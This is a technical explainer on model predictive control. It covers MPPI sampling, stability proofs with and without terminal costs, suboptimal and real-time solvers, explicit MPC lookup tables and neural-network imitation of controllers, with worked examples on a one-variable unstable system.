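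A gradient step on F also need not be local in the way a gradient step on J is. Fiedler and Borghi give an example with one variable y and two valleys. The deeper valley has a minimum cost of 0 at y = 0, and the other has a minimum cost of 1 at y = 3. A solver that follows the slope of the cost from y = 4 stops at 3. MPPI with infinitely many samples and a spread of 0.35 also stops near 3. With a spread of 1, the smoothing removes the valley at y = 3. Enough samples reach the deeper valley to pull the average across, and repeated updates end near 0.

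They prove a general version of this. If the best plan is unique and every plan far from it is clearly worse, then repeated updates approach the best plan from any starting plan within a chosen distance, provided the temperature is low enough. This holds even if the cost has many other valleys, corners and jumps. At very low temperatures, even one update can land close to the best plan. The same formula can therefore make a small downhill correction or search for the global optimum, depending on the temperature and the spread.

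### The spread also sets the strength of the feedback

A narrow spread can make the controller unstable, even though it keeps most samples about as good as the old plan. Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026) prove this in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* for linear models with quadratic costs, and the result holds even with infinitely many samples. To rule out a short horizon as the cause, they make the terminal cost equal to the value function, so that an exact planner would apply the optimal policy.

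For the doubling number, that terminal cost is 4.236x². With a single planned input, the exact planner would apply −1.618x. When the controller shifts its old plan forward, nothing remains of it, so it centres its samples on 0. The weighted average then covers only a fraction g of the distance from 0 to −1.618x:

g = 10.47σ² / (λ + 10.47σ²)

The controller applies −1.618gx, so the next state is (2 − 1.618g)x. This is closer to zero than x only if g is above 0.618, which requires σ² to exceed 0.155λ.

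With λ = 1, x shrinks by 17% at every step when the spread is 0.5 but grows by 21% when it is 0.3. More samples can't stop the growth because the formula already assumes infinitely many. Each update at the smaller spread lowers the smoothed cost for its own planning problem, but it moves the input too little to keep x from growing before the next update.

With a longer plan, the controller carries over most of its old inputs, and a small spread makes it almost repeat them, so it approaches open-loop control. Ito and colleagues tested this in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart that has to keep it upright. In their theory, the threshold was a variance of 0.033. With variances up to 0.032, the pole fell in all ten runs, and with variances of 0.1 or more it never fell. The results were the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 samples.

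Increasing the spread σ or lowering the temperature λ would make the feedback stronger. In these linear problems the two changes have the same effect, because only the ratio σ²/λ matters. Both also concentrate the weight on fewer samples. Ito and colleagues propose using derivatives to compute the first one or two inputs, which provides the stabilizing feedback, and sampling only the rest.

Their version kept the pendulum upright at every spread they tried. With 16 samples, it also made a simulated four-legged robot walk 4.8 m in 12 s, compared with 2.6 m for ordinary MPPI. Comparing by sample count favors the new method, which needed 257 rollouts per step to process those 16 samples. But even with 256 samples, ordinary MPPI made the robot walk only 3.5 m.

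### How many samples are enough?

Until recently, there was little theory about MPPI with a finite number of samples. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, separate two errors. The first comes from the temperature, which makes the weighted average differ from the best plan even with infinitely many samples. The second comes from sampling, because a finite set of samples gives only an estimate of that average.

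The assumptions are fairly weak. The model is exact, the inputs are limited to a convex set, and the cost is bounded and changes at a limited rate, though it may have corners and many local minima. The best plan must be unique, with every distant plan clearly worse, and the planner must have some chance of drawing samples near it. Under these conditions, the temperature error goes to zero as λ does.

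For the sampling error, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the plan from K samples and the plan from infinitely many is at most

4 u_max √(mN / (Kδ)) exp(C² / (2λ²))

where u_max is the largest allowed input, m is the number of inputs per step, N is the horizon and C is the highest possible cost. The square root means that halving the error takes four times as many samples. The exponential means that lowering the temperature, which reduces the temperature error, can greatly increase the number of samples needed.

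The doubling number shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose the planner draws first inputs uniformly between −2 and 0 and must come within 0.1 of the infinite-sample answer with 95% probability. Subtracting 3 from every cost leaves the weights unchanged and makes C equal to 2. At λ = 1, the bound then requires 7 million samples. A sharper form, which uses the variation in the weights instead of the highest cost, requires about 160,000. A direct calculation with the usual normal approximation gives about 60.

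At λ = 0.5 the first bound rises to more than a trillion, while the direct calculation falls to about 40. So a lower temperature doesn't always require more samples, though it does when a plan contains many inputs, because few random plans are good in all of them.

Lei and colleagues observed the trade-off in simulations of a four-jointed arm reaching through a narrow passage, with plans of 20 inputs. At 5,000 samples, lower temperatures generally increased the sampling error. As predicted, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample count. It was also smaller when the samples were centred on a good plan, so a good warm start can replace some of the samples.

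Fiedler and Borghi also give a sample count for their convergence result, further assuming that the cost is bowl-shaped near the best plan. The count grows in proportion to 1/ε^d, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of inputs in the plan. For 20 inputs, halving the error multiplies the count by about a million. They present the theorem as proof that suitable settings exist, and don't claim that an engineer could easily calculate them.

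Long plans are especially hard to sample when the system is unstable. In a 20-step plan for the doubling number, adding noise with a spread of 1 to every input typically moves the last state about 600,000 away from where the plan would have taken it, even if the samples are centred on the best plan. Pan and colleagues prove that, for a class of unstable linear systems, the number of samples needed to find one good sequence grows exponentially with the horizon.

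A planner that finds a good plan once may still fail to steer the system over a long time, because each control step brings new random errors. Two of the 2026 papers extend the stability theory for exact MPC, covered in the next section, to sampling. Lei and colleagues show that with a long enough horizon, a low enough temperature and enough samples, the system will enter a small region around its goal within a limited time, with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses. They do not show that it stays there, because an occasional bad draw can push it out again.

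Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, get a more specific result for a narrower case, with a linear model, a quadratic cost, random disturbances and a terminal cost equal to the value function. The expected distance from the goal then shrinks exponentially to a floor, as long as the state stays within a bounded region. More samples lower this floor but can't remove the part that comes from the temperature.

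Their test system was a double integrator, like the cart in the previous section but with a quadratic cost. With a constant chosen for this benchmark, their formula gave a requirement of 153 samples. In simulations without disturbances, the system was unstable with 10 or 20 samples, barely stable with 50 and clearly stable with 200, so the formula was conservative by a factor of about three. Ito and colleagues' work implies that drawing many samples isn't enough, since a controller that spreads them too narrowly can fail with any number.

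### From a rally car to a humanoid

MPPI became known through driving. Fiedler and Borghi trace it to a 2016 paper on aggressive driving by Grady Williams and colleagues, who used it to race a one-fifth-scale rally car while a graphics processor ran the rollouts in parallel. Cars also suit the method because they don't go out of control when the inputs are slightly wrong. Pan and colleagues point out that most of MPPI's successes have been on systems like this, including cars, four-legged robots and slow manipulation, and contrast them with quadrotors and humanoids.

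Pan and colleagues tried to extend sampling to a humanoid, the full-size Unitree H1. They used 32 samples per update. In 8 of them, a feedback rule adjusted the inputs at every step of the rollout based on the simulated state, which kept the simulated robot from falling over. The other 24 used ordinary noise to look for plans the feedback rule would miss.

With this mixture, the robot walked across a room and, in a separate test, placed a cylinder in a cart. Ordinary MPPI failed at both tasks. The gain over a planner that uses derivatives was small, with an average distance from the intended path of 0.70 m against the other planner's 0.93 m, and both figures varied widely. Pan and colleagues suspect the cause was the motion-capture system that measured the robot's state, which was too slow and imprecise to show exactly when a foot touched the floor.

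## Why does re-solving a short problem steer the system to its goal?

Re-solving a short problem doesn't always steer the system to its goal. Pannek and Worthmann (2011) warn that replacing one long control problem with a series of short ones can make a system unstable. A controlled system is *stable* if its state approaches the goal and if a state that starts near the goal stays near it.

For the doubling number, with x' = 2x + u and a stage cost of x² + u², the outcome depends on the horizon. These figures are for a start at x = 1 and no terminal cost:

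| Horizon | Input | Each step multiplies x by | Cost predicted by the first plan | Total cost actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | −x | 1 | 3 | infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5 | 4 | 4.333 |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.238 |
| No end | −1.618x | 0.382 | 4.236 | 4.236 |

Short horizons fail because an input adds u² to the cost immediately, but its benefit is a smaller x at every later step, and a plan includes only the benefits within its horizon. With a horizon of 1 there are none, so the best input is 0. With a horizon of 2, the plan uses x² as the cost of the next state, although the lowest total cost from that state is 4.236x², so the controller corrects too little. With a horizon of 3, the plan uses 3x², which is high enough to make x shrink.

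Lengthening the horizon can make no difference until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a robot's target lies just behind a wall. Standing still costs 1 per step. Going round the wall costs 2 per step for four steps and nothing after that, because the robot first has to move away from the target. The detour costs 8 in total, so standing still is cheaper at every horizon up to 7, and the two plans tie at 8. The robot reliably sets off only with a horizon of 9 or more, even though the detour takes four steps. Grüne's 2009 lecture slides contain an example with two state variables and a tightly limited input, in which MPC is stable with a horizon of 11 but not with a shorter one.

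### Charging for the end of the plan

A terminal cost can make up for a short horizon. Bellman's equation implies that a controller whose terminal cost is the exact value function needs to look only one step ahead. For the doubling number, that function is 4.236x², so using it as the terminal cost gives the optimal input, −1.618x, at every horizon. Rawlings and Mayne (2012), in *Postface to “Model Predictive Control”*, note that the policy of any linear-quadratic regulator is likewise independent of the horizon when the terminal cost is the exact value function.

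The robot behind the wall also needs only one step of planning if its terminal cost is the remaining cost of the detour. Standing still for a step then costs 1 + 8 = 9, and setting off costs 2 + 6 = 8.

Engineers seldom know the exact value function, so they need to know how much error in the terminal cost the controller can tolerate. With a terminal cost of px² and a horizon of 1, each step multiplies x by 2/(1 + p), which brings x to zero whenever p is above 1. If p is 10, more than twice the correct value, the controller corrects harder than it should, but its total cost is only 5% above the optimum. If p is below 1, x grows without limit. For this system, overestimating the future cost is much safer than underestimating it.

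As p increases, the input approaches −2x, which takes x to zero in one step. The designer can get the same behaviour by requiring every plan to end at exactly zero.

### The stability proof

The standard proof covers both a terminal cost and a requirement on where plans end. It assumes an exact model and a stage cost that is zero at the goal and increases with distance from it. The designer also chooses a *terminal set*, X₀, in which every plan must end, and a terminal cost, F. Together they must satisfy a condition: for every state z in the terminal set, there is a safe input v, within all the limits, such that

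1. the next state, f(z, v), is also in the terminal set;
2. F(f(z, v)) ≤ F(z) − ℓ(z, v).

The second requirement means that one more step reduces the terminal cost by at least that step's stage cost. In effect, F(z) has to be at least the total stage cost of a safe route from z to the goal.

Let V_N(x) be the cost of the best plan with horizon N from state x.

1. At state x, the solver finds the best plan, u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1). It ends at some state z in the terminal set and costs V_N(x).
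2. The controller applies u(0). Because the model is exact, the system moves to the predicted state x(1).
3. Remove u(0) from the plan and add the safe input v at the end. The new sequence, u(1), …, u(N−1), v, obeys all the limits and ends in the terminal set.
4. Compared with the old plan, the new one saves ℓ(x, u(0)) and F(z), and adds ℓ(z, v) and F(f(z, v)). By the second requirement, the additions come to no more than F(z). The shifted plan therefore costs at most V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).
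5. The next search returns the best plan from x(1), which can't cost more than the shifted one. So

V_N(x(1)) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

At every step, the optimal cost V_N falls by at least the stage cost just incurred. V_N can never fall below zero, so the stage costs over all time add up to no more than its starting value. Because this sum is finite, the stage costs must shrink to zero, which happens only if the state approaches the goal. Mathematicians call a quantity that keeps falling in this way a *Lyapunov function*. Proving that a state near the goal stays near it also requires V_N to be small near the goal.

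The proof shows that the actual cost is at most the predicted cost. For example, if the doubling number starts at 1 and every plan has a horizon of 2 and must end at zero, the first plan predicts a cost of 4.333 and the actual cost is 4.25. In the table, which covers runs without terminal conditions, every predicted cost is too low.

The condition on F is sufficient but not necessary. For the doubling number with terminal cost px², it requires p to be at least 4.236, but any p above 1 works. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2022), in *Model Predictive Control: Theory, Computation, and Design*, acknowledge that such conditions are only sufficient.

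Their textbook also extends the proof to stage costs that omit part of the state. For example, a heating controller's stage cost might include errors in air temperature but not in wall temperature. The proof then requires that the omitted part settles whenever the included part and the inputs do. Otherwise the cost could go to zero while the omitted part drifts away.

### Always having a plan

The third step of the proof also shows that if a controller has an allowed plan now, it will have one at the next step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. Without it, a controller can obey every limit and still steer the system to a state from which no allowed plan exists.

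Suppose a cart moves at 3 m/s toward a wall 6 m away, and its stage cost favours speed. The cart can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 4.5 m to stop. If its controller plans one second ahead and only requires the cart not to pass the wall, it can plan to stay at 3 m/s. A second later, the cart is 3 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time, but the controller can still plan another second at 3 m/s, which takes the cart exactly to the wall. After that second, the solver finds no allowed plan.

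Requiring every plan to end with the cart at rest prevents this. A cart at rest can stay at rest, so the controller can always finish the old plan and then do nothing. The requirement also limits the cart's speed more than necessary. With a one-second horizon, the cart can never travel faster than 1 m/s, because it must be able to stop before the plan ends. Reaching 3 m/s would require a three-second horizon.

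The doubling number shows the same effect if its input has to stay between −1 and 1. The policy −1.618x obeys this limit when x is between −0.618 and 0.618, and it keeps x in that range, so the range can serve as the terminal set, with 4.236x² as the terminal cost. With a horizon of 1, x can reach the terminal set from starting values up to 0.809 in magnitude. A horizon of 2 raises this bound to 0.905, and a horizon of 3 raises it to 0.952. With longer horizons the bound approaches 1, beyond which no controller can stop x from growing.

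For nonlinear systems, designers commonly construct the terminal set by first approximating the model near the goal with a linear one. They then compute a feedback rule for the linear model and look for a region in which the rule obeys the limits and its cost stays below F. Chen and Allgöwer used such a terminal set, and point out that their scheme works from every state for which the solver can find an allowed plan.

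### Terminal conditions or a longer horizon?

Many engineers leave out terminal conditions altogether. Chen (2020), in *Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight*, cites uses in robotics, smart grids and autonomous driving, and observes that most MPC algorithms in wide engineering use have no terminal cost. He objects to the standard theory because a suitable terminal cost F is hard to find, and for large, complicated systems it may be impossible. He adds that a cautious designer may choose an F so large that it outweighs the stage costs, which express what the controller should achieve. He also objects that the theory's conditions do not depend on the horizon, although engineers often find that a longer horizon stabilizes a system that a shorter one does not.

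David Mayne, who co-wrote the textbook, defends terminal conditions by arguing that certain design requirements cannot be met without a terminal constraint. The constraint may be implicit, meaning that plans satisfy it without the solver enforcing it.

Grüne sets out the alternative, which is to prove that a long enough horizon is sufficient by itself. The proof has to change, because without terminal conditions the optimal cost generally falls by less than the stage cost. A plan with one step fewer leaves out one cost, so V_{N−1} is never higher than V_N. Bellman's equation gives

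V_N(x) = ℓ(x, u(0)) + V_{N−1}(x(1))

At the next step, the controller again plans N steps ahead. V_N(x(1)) is usually higher than V_{N−1}(x(1)) because it includes the cost of one more step, which the old plan didn't cover.

Stability doesn't require the full fall, however. It is enough that the optimal cost falls by at least a fixed fraction α of the stage cost, with α above zero:

V_N(x(1)) ≤ V_N(x) − α ℓ(x, u(0))

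To guarantee such an α, Grüne needs only upper bounds on the cost of planning. For each number of steps K, let γ_K be a number such that the best K-step plan from any state costs at most γ_K times the lowest possible stage cost at that state. If A is the product of γ_i − 1 for i from 2 to N, and B is the product of γ_i over the same range, then

α = 1 − (γ_N − 1) A / (B − A)

If the bounds γ_K stay below a fixed limit, α approaches 1 as the horizon increases, so the controlled system is stable for every sufficiently long horizon. Its total cost is at most the optimal total cost divided by α.

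For the doubling number, the lowest possible stage cost is x², so each γ_K is the number that multiplies x² in the K-step cost: 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on. The formula can then be compared with the fraction by which the cost actually falls:

| Horizon | Fraction guaranteed by the formula | Actual fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.923 |
| 4 | −0.97 | 0.991 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.9998 |

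The shortest horizon at which the formula guarantees stability is 6, twice the length needed. At that horizon, it guarantees only that the total cost is at most 13 times the optimum, while the real excess is less than one part in a million. The gap is large because the formula uses only the γ values.

Grüne notes that a different stage cost can shorten the horizon needed for stability. If the stage cost penalizes the doubling number's input by 0.5u² instead of u², a controller with a horizon of 2 multiplies x by 0.667 at every step, so the system is stable.

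Dropping the terminal set also removes the simple argument for recursive feasibility. One can instead show that from every state within the limits, some input keeps the system within them, but Grüne calls this very difficult to check in general. Another result is that, under suitable conditions, the set of starting states from which the controller can always find a feasible plan becomes arbitrarily large as the horizon increases.

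Chen considers "sufficiently large" horizons unrealistic for many applications because the search takes too long. His own condition is that the plan can be extended by one step that costs no more than its first step, where each step's cost covers an input and the state it produces. If the condition holds, shifting the plan cannot increase its cost, by the same argument as in the standard proof. The condition is accurate for the doubling number. At a horizon of 2, both steps cost 2x², and x neither grows nor shrinks. At a horizon of 3, the first step costs 2.5x² and the extra one only 0.5x², and x shrinks. For a complicated system, though, someone still has to verify the condition at every state the system might reach.

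Two works connect MPC with terminal conditions to MPC without them. *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (Schulze Darup and Cannon, 2015) shows how to use a terminal set and terminal cost to calculate a horizon long enough to make them unnecessary. *Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems with and without Time-Delays* (Reble, 2013) constructs a single framework in which both approaches are limiting cases. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about practical trade-offs than mathematics. Terminal conditions take work to design and may exclude useful plans, whereas long horizons take computing time at every step.

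### How good does the search have to be?

The proofs so far assume that the solver finds the best plan, but a solver for a nonlinear problem may run out of time or stop at a local optimum. With terminal conditions, the system can still be stable, because the last step of the standard proof requires only that the new plan's cost be no higher than the shifted plan's.

Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, established mild conditions under which a controller can stabilize a system without exact, global optimization. The method works roughly as follows:

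1. Find any plan that obeys the limits and ends in the terminal set.
2. Apply its first input, shift the rest forward, and add a safe input at the end.
3. Use the available time to look for a cheaper plan. If there isn't one to be found in time, keep the shifted plan.
4. Return to the second step.

Suppose the doubling number starts at 1, and every three-step plan must end at zero. The plan −1, −1, −2 meets this requirement at a cost of 9. If the solver never improves this plan and only shifts it, the next plans are −1, −2, 0 at a cost of 7 and −2, 0, 0 at a cost of 5, after which x is zero. The best three-step plan from the start costs 4.25. So the shift and the terminal condition are enough to reach the goal, and the search lowers the cost of getting there.

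A controller that never improves its plan runs in open loop, and it succeeds here only because the model is exact. After a disturbance, the shifted plan may no longer end at zero, so the solver would have to repair it.

The robot with a wall across its path also doesn't need the global optimum. If its solver never finds the shorter route around the wall's right-hand end, the robot still reaches its goal, but it travels 11.7 m instead of 10.2 m.

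A poor plan can move the state away from the goal even when it is already there. Suppose x is zero and the plan is 1, −2, 0. The plan obeys the rules, since it also ends at zero, but it moves x to 1 and back. A falling cost alone therefore doesn't ensure that a state near the goal stays there. Suboptimal schemes need an extra condition, for example that a plan's inputs must be small when the state is close to the goal.

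In *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright prove that suboptimal controllers can bring the state to the goal exponentially fast and tolerate small disturbances and measurement errors. Rawlings and Mayne conclude that suboptimal MPC has the same kind of robustness as optimal MPC.

In *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues take a weighted average of the shifted plan and a plan from any other controller, which need not be stabilizing by itself. The method is for linear systems, and the solver only has to choose the weights. In the doubling example, the shifted plan −1, −2, 0 costs 7, and another controller's plan of −2, 0, 0 might cost 5. Their midpoint, −1.5, −1, 0, costs 4.5, and the best weighted average costs 4.333. Because the model is linear and the limits are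 convex, the average of two plans that satisfy the limits also satisfies them, whereas the average of two routes around a wall could run into the wall.

These results depend on comparing the new plan's cost with the shifted plan's, so they don't apply to MPPI, which doesn't make that comparison for the plan it returns.

### A solver that never finishes

A solver can also be too slow to finish even an ordinary search between measurements. If the controller waits for the search to finish, it gets an accurate plan based on an old measurement. It can predict where the system will be when the search ends and plan from there, but it will still respond late to any disturbance during the search. Applying an unfinished plan avoids the delay but is less accurate. Gros (2016) uses this "real-time dilemma" to explain the appeal of real-time iteration, in which the solver makes one correction per measurement.

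In *A Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Nonlinear Optimization in Optimal Feedback Control*, Diehl, Bock and Schlöder (2005) divide each cycle into three phases. The solver prepares before the measurement, gives feedback as soon as the measurement arrives, and then moves to the next problem by adding the correction to the whole trajectory and removing the step that has passed.

The preparation is possible because the measured state enters the problem in only one place, the equation that sets the first state of the plan. In the simplest case, without limits, the feedback phase is a short formula:

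u = q − K(x − s)

where q is the planned input, s is the state the solver expected, x is the measured state, and K is a matrix computed in advance. The formula corrects the planned input in proportion to the error in the expected state.

Diehl and his co-authors prove that the corrections shrink. If d_k is the size of the correction at step k, then

d_{k+1} ≤ (κ + ω d_k / 2) d_k

Here κ measures the error in the solver's approximate second derivatives, and ω measures how quickly those approximations change from one trajectory to another. If the bracket is below 1 at the first step, each later correction is at most that fraction of the one before it. With κ = 0.2, ω = 1 and a first correction of 0.6, the fraction is 0.5, and after five steps the trajectory is within 0.04 of the exact solution.

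This theorem covers a task with a fixed finishing time, so the horizon becomes one step shorter at each measurement. If nothing disturbs the system, the rest of the best plan stays optimal by the principle of optimality, so the solver keeps converging to the same trajectory. The theorem leaves out limits on states and inputs, although real implementations include them. In a numerical experiment, the scheme steered an unstable kite into a looping flight path from a starting state that was not known in advance.

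In ordinary MPC the horizon moves forward, and a new step enters each problem. The solver is then chasing a solution that moves with the system, and the system moves according to the solver's unfinished answers. Diehl, Findeisen and colleagues (2003), in *Nominal Stability of the Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe this as one coupled system:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, ũ(x_k, w_k))

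w_{k+1} = F(x_k, w_k)

In these equations, x is the physical state, w is the solver's current guess, ũ is the input the controller takes from w, and F is the solver's rule for updating w (not the terminal cost). The state of the whole system includes both x and w, because x alone isn't enough to predict what happens next. Two identical plants in the same state x will receive different inputs if their solvers hold different guesses.

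The doubling number shows why the coupling matters. Give the controller a horizon of 1 and the exact terminal cost, so that the best input is −1.618x. A solver like the one above would find this input in a single correction, because the problem is quadratic. Suppose instead that a cruder solver starts from the last input applied, w, and moves a fraction g of the way to the best one. The controller applies

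u = (1 − g)w − 1.618g x

and u becomes the next w. For a fixed x, this solver converges to the best input for any g between 0 and 1. The best policy also brings x to zero. Yet the two together are stable only if g is greater than 0.5.

With g = 0.4, starting from x = 1 and w = 0, x rises to 1.44, swings back to −2.60, and keeps swinging more widely. The solver would remove 99% of its error in ten corrections if x stayed fixed, but x keeps changing, so the solver keeps applying a correction that was right for an earlier x. With g = 0.8, the swings die out.

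The standard proof doesn't cover such a case, because it assumes that each new plan is at least as good as the shifted one, and a single correction toward a nonlinear optimum doesn't guarantee that. The 2003 paper instead shows that the solver's corrections shrink while the physical state stays within a certain region. Once the solver's error is small enough, the loss it causes is less than the fall in the optimal cost, so the state also moves toward the goal. Together, these two arguments show that the state and the solver's guess both converge, even after a considerable disturbance to both. The proof requires every plan to end at the goal, and again leaves out other limits.

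Later versions of the method do more computation before the next measurement arrives. In the version Frey, Nurkanović and Diehl describe in *Advanced-Step Real-Time Iterations with Four Levels*, the controller uses the preparation phase to predict the next state and run extra, less computationally demanding corrections for it. When the measurement arrives, the controller still has to solve only one prepared quadratic program, but it starts from a better guess.

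## Can the search be computed in advance and removed?

A real-time iteration solver does part of its work before each measurement arrives. For some systems, engineers can do all of it before they switch the controller on. If the model and all the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, a computer can work out the best first input for every state and store the results in a table, so the controller looks up its input instead of searching for it.

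This method is called *explicit MPC*. The 2000 conference paper *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* presented an algorithm for computing the table and noted that the controller keeps all the stability and performance properties of ordinary MPC. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) showed that the resulting policy is continuous and piecewise linear, made of straight pieces that join without jumps. For systems too large or too nonlinear for a table, engineers can train a neural network to imitate the search.

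### A controller with three regions

For the doubling number, x' = 2x + u, with a horizon of 3 and no terminal cost, the best plan without input limits is −1.5x, −0.5x, 0. If inputs are limited to between −1 and 1, this plan is still the best when x is between −2/3 and 2/3, because it obeys the limits.

Now suppose x is above 2/3. The last input is 0, and the best second input is minus the next state, as long as the limits allow it. The cost of the plan then depends only on the first input, u:

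J = x² + u² + 3(2x + u)²

Its slope with respect to u is 8u + 12x. At u = −1 the slope is 12x − 8, which is positive for every x above 2/3. A weaker correction would raise the cost, and a stronger one isn't allowed, so the best first input is −1. (Above x = 1 the second input also reaches its limit, which makes the slope steeper.) The same argument with the signs reversed gives +1 when x is below −2/3.

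| State | Input |
|---|---|
| x below −2/3 | 1 |
| x from −2/3 to 2/3 | −1.5x |
| x above 2/3 | −1 |

To use the table, the controller multiplies x by −1.5, then replaces any result below −1 with −1 and any result above 1 with 1. This takes one multiplication and two comparisons, and it gives exactly the same inputs as the optimizer.

The table has an entry for x = 1.2, although with these limits no controller can bring x to zero from a magnitude of 1 or more. Rearranging the model shows why:

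x' − 1 = 2(x − 1) + (u + 1)

The last bracket can't be negative, because u is at least −1. So if x is above 1, its distance above 1 at least doubles at every step, whatever the controller does. Starting from 1.01, x passes 11 within ten steps.

When x is just below 1, the doubling helps the controller. Starting from 0.99, full correction brings x to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and then 0.36, after which x halves at every step.

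### Where the regions come from

The general method depends on which limits the best plan reaches exactly. Engineers call these limits *active*. Arnström and Axehill (2024), in *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver*, set out the derivation, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which limits are active, treat them as equations, and ignore the others.
2. Solve the remaining problem with linear algebra. The answer gives every input in the plan as a constant plus fixed multiples of the state variables.
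3. Find the states for which the plan obeys the limits that step 1 ignored.
4. Among those, keep the states for which no active limit has a negative multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. If it is negative, a plan that stays clear of the limit would cost less.

Steps 3 and 4 produce linear inequalities in the state, so the states that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, called a *critical region*.

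In the doubling example, when only the lower limit on the first input is active, the plan is −1, 1 − 2x, 0. The multiplier is 12x − 8, so this region begins at x = 2/3. It ends at x = 1, where the second input also reaches −1. With the mirror images, the full plan has five regions. The controller applies only the first input, which is −1 on both sides of x = 1, so the five regions merge into three.

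Each of the three inputs has an upper and a lower limit, so there are 2⁶ = 64 guesses to try in step 1, and only five give a region. For larger problems, trying every guess is impractical. Arnström and Axehill start from one guess that works and move to others by adding or removing one limit at a time, and they prove that this finds every region required for the table. On 100 test problems, their program was about a hundred times faster than two established packages.

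### How quickly the table grows

A faster program doesn't make the table smaller. A problem with q limits can have up to 2^q regions. Bemporad (2015), in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, notes that the real number is much lower, partly because an input can't be at its upper and lower limits at once, but still typically grows exponentially with q. His electric motor example has 18 limits, which would allow up to 262,144 regions, but it has 215, which a laptop computed in 5.3 seconds.

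A longer horizon adds limits, because each one applies again at every extra step. With a single state variable this matters little. Each extra step adds only two regions to the doubling number's plan, and they still merge into three. With two state variables the growth is faster. Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, computed tables for a double integrator, like the cart in the earlier example, with limits on its speed and acceleration:

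| Horizon | Regions | Time to compute the table | Most operations needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 s | 25 |
| 5 | 51 | 1.0 s | 45 |
| 10 | 191 | 7.3 s | 60 |
| 15 | 437 | 27.0 s | 65 |

The last column grows slowly because the controller follows a search tree instead of checking the regions one by one. Each test in the tree determines which side of a line the state is on and rules out many regions at once. With 437 regions, the controller needs at most 12 tests before it can calculate the input. The tree has 1,195 nodes, so the faster search uses more memory.

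Tøndel and Johansen also computed a table for a laboratory model helicopter with six state variables and two rotors. The table had 33 regions with a horizon of one step and 2,528 with a horizon of three. The larger table took almost twelve minutes to compute on a processor of the time. The controller acts a hundred times a second, so three steps cover only 0.03 seconds.

They avoided this by restricting the plans. With a horizon of 50 and only one free parameter describing the planned inputs, the table had 49 regions and took three seconds to compute. In simulation, this controller had a clearly lower total cost than the one with 2,528 regions, because looking further ahead helped more than choosing every input freely.

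Another remedy is to run ordinary MPC in simulation and store only the regions the state visits most. When the state is outside those regions, Bemporad's lookup rule can still produce an input by extending the formula of the stored region whose boundaries the state violates least, but this input may break the limits.

Small tables take little memory. An example in the software guide *Explicit MPC* has 35 formulas and stores 992 real numbers and 1,294 integers, which take a few kilobytes each. Engineers value explicit MPC for its speed and because they can know the longest possible computing time in advance, which is harder to establish for an iterative solver. Jost and Mönnigmann consider explicit MPC useful only for small systems, and propose instead using some of the precomputed information to speed up the online search.

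### Training a network to copy the search

A neural network can store a policy without listing its regions. In *imitation learning*, engineers run MPC offline from many states, record the input it computes for each, and adjust the network's weights until its outputs are close to those inputs. The searches can take as long as they need because they run offline and don't have to finish within a control interval.

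The three-region controller is itself a small neural network. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough:

u = 1 − max(0, 1.5x + 1) + max(0, 1.5x − 1)

At x = 0.8 this gives 1 − 2.2 + 0.2 = −1, which matches the table. *YANNs* (2025) presents networks that represent piecewise linear functions exactly. A network trained on examples is usually only approximate, and most nonlinear models have no exact table to compare it with.

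The gain in speed depends on how slow the search was. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the controller had to produce an input every millisecond. Exact MPC consistently took longer than that, while the network finished in time. Over 40 simulated impacts, both controllers stayed within the limits, which a simpler speed controller repeatedly violated.

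*Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) trained a network with ten hidden units to imitate a controller that looked only two steps ahead. The controller was already fast, and the network only cut computing time from 7.2 to 5.3 microseconds. But the network's computing time depends only on its size, so the same network could learn from a more thorough search that is too slow to run in real time.

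Small errors in the copy can cause failure near the edge of what the controller can recover from. Suppose a network's output for the doubling number may be wrong by up to 0.05. From x = 0.96 the correct input is −1, but the network might apply −0.95, which takes x to 0.97. If the error persists, x goes to 0.99 and then to 1.03, from which it cannot recover. The network still brings x to within about 0.1 of zero from any start below 0.95 in magnitude.

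*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) handles approximation error in two stages. The designer first chooses a maximum error and builds an MPC controller that can tolerate it, treating the error as a disturbance to the state. The designer then constructs a neural network that approximates this controller to within the chosen error. The paper also cites an approach that checks each network output while the system runs and uses a fallback from MPC when an output fails the check.

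### Amortizing a planner

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, call the same idea *planner amortization*, because the planning computation is done once, during training, and each later decision takes little computation. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, tested it on two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a small humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom. Both had to walk forward, walk backward and reach a series of target poses.

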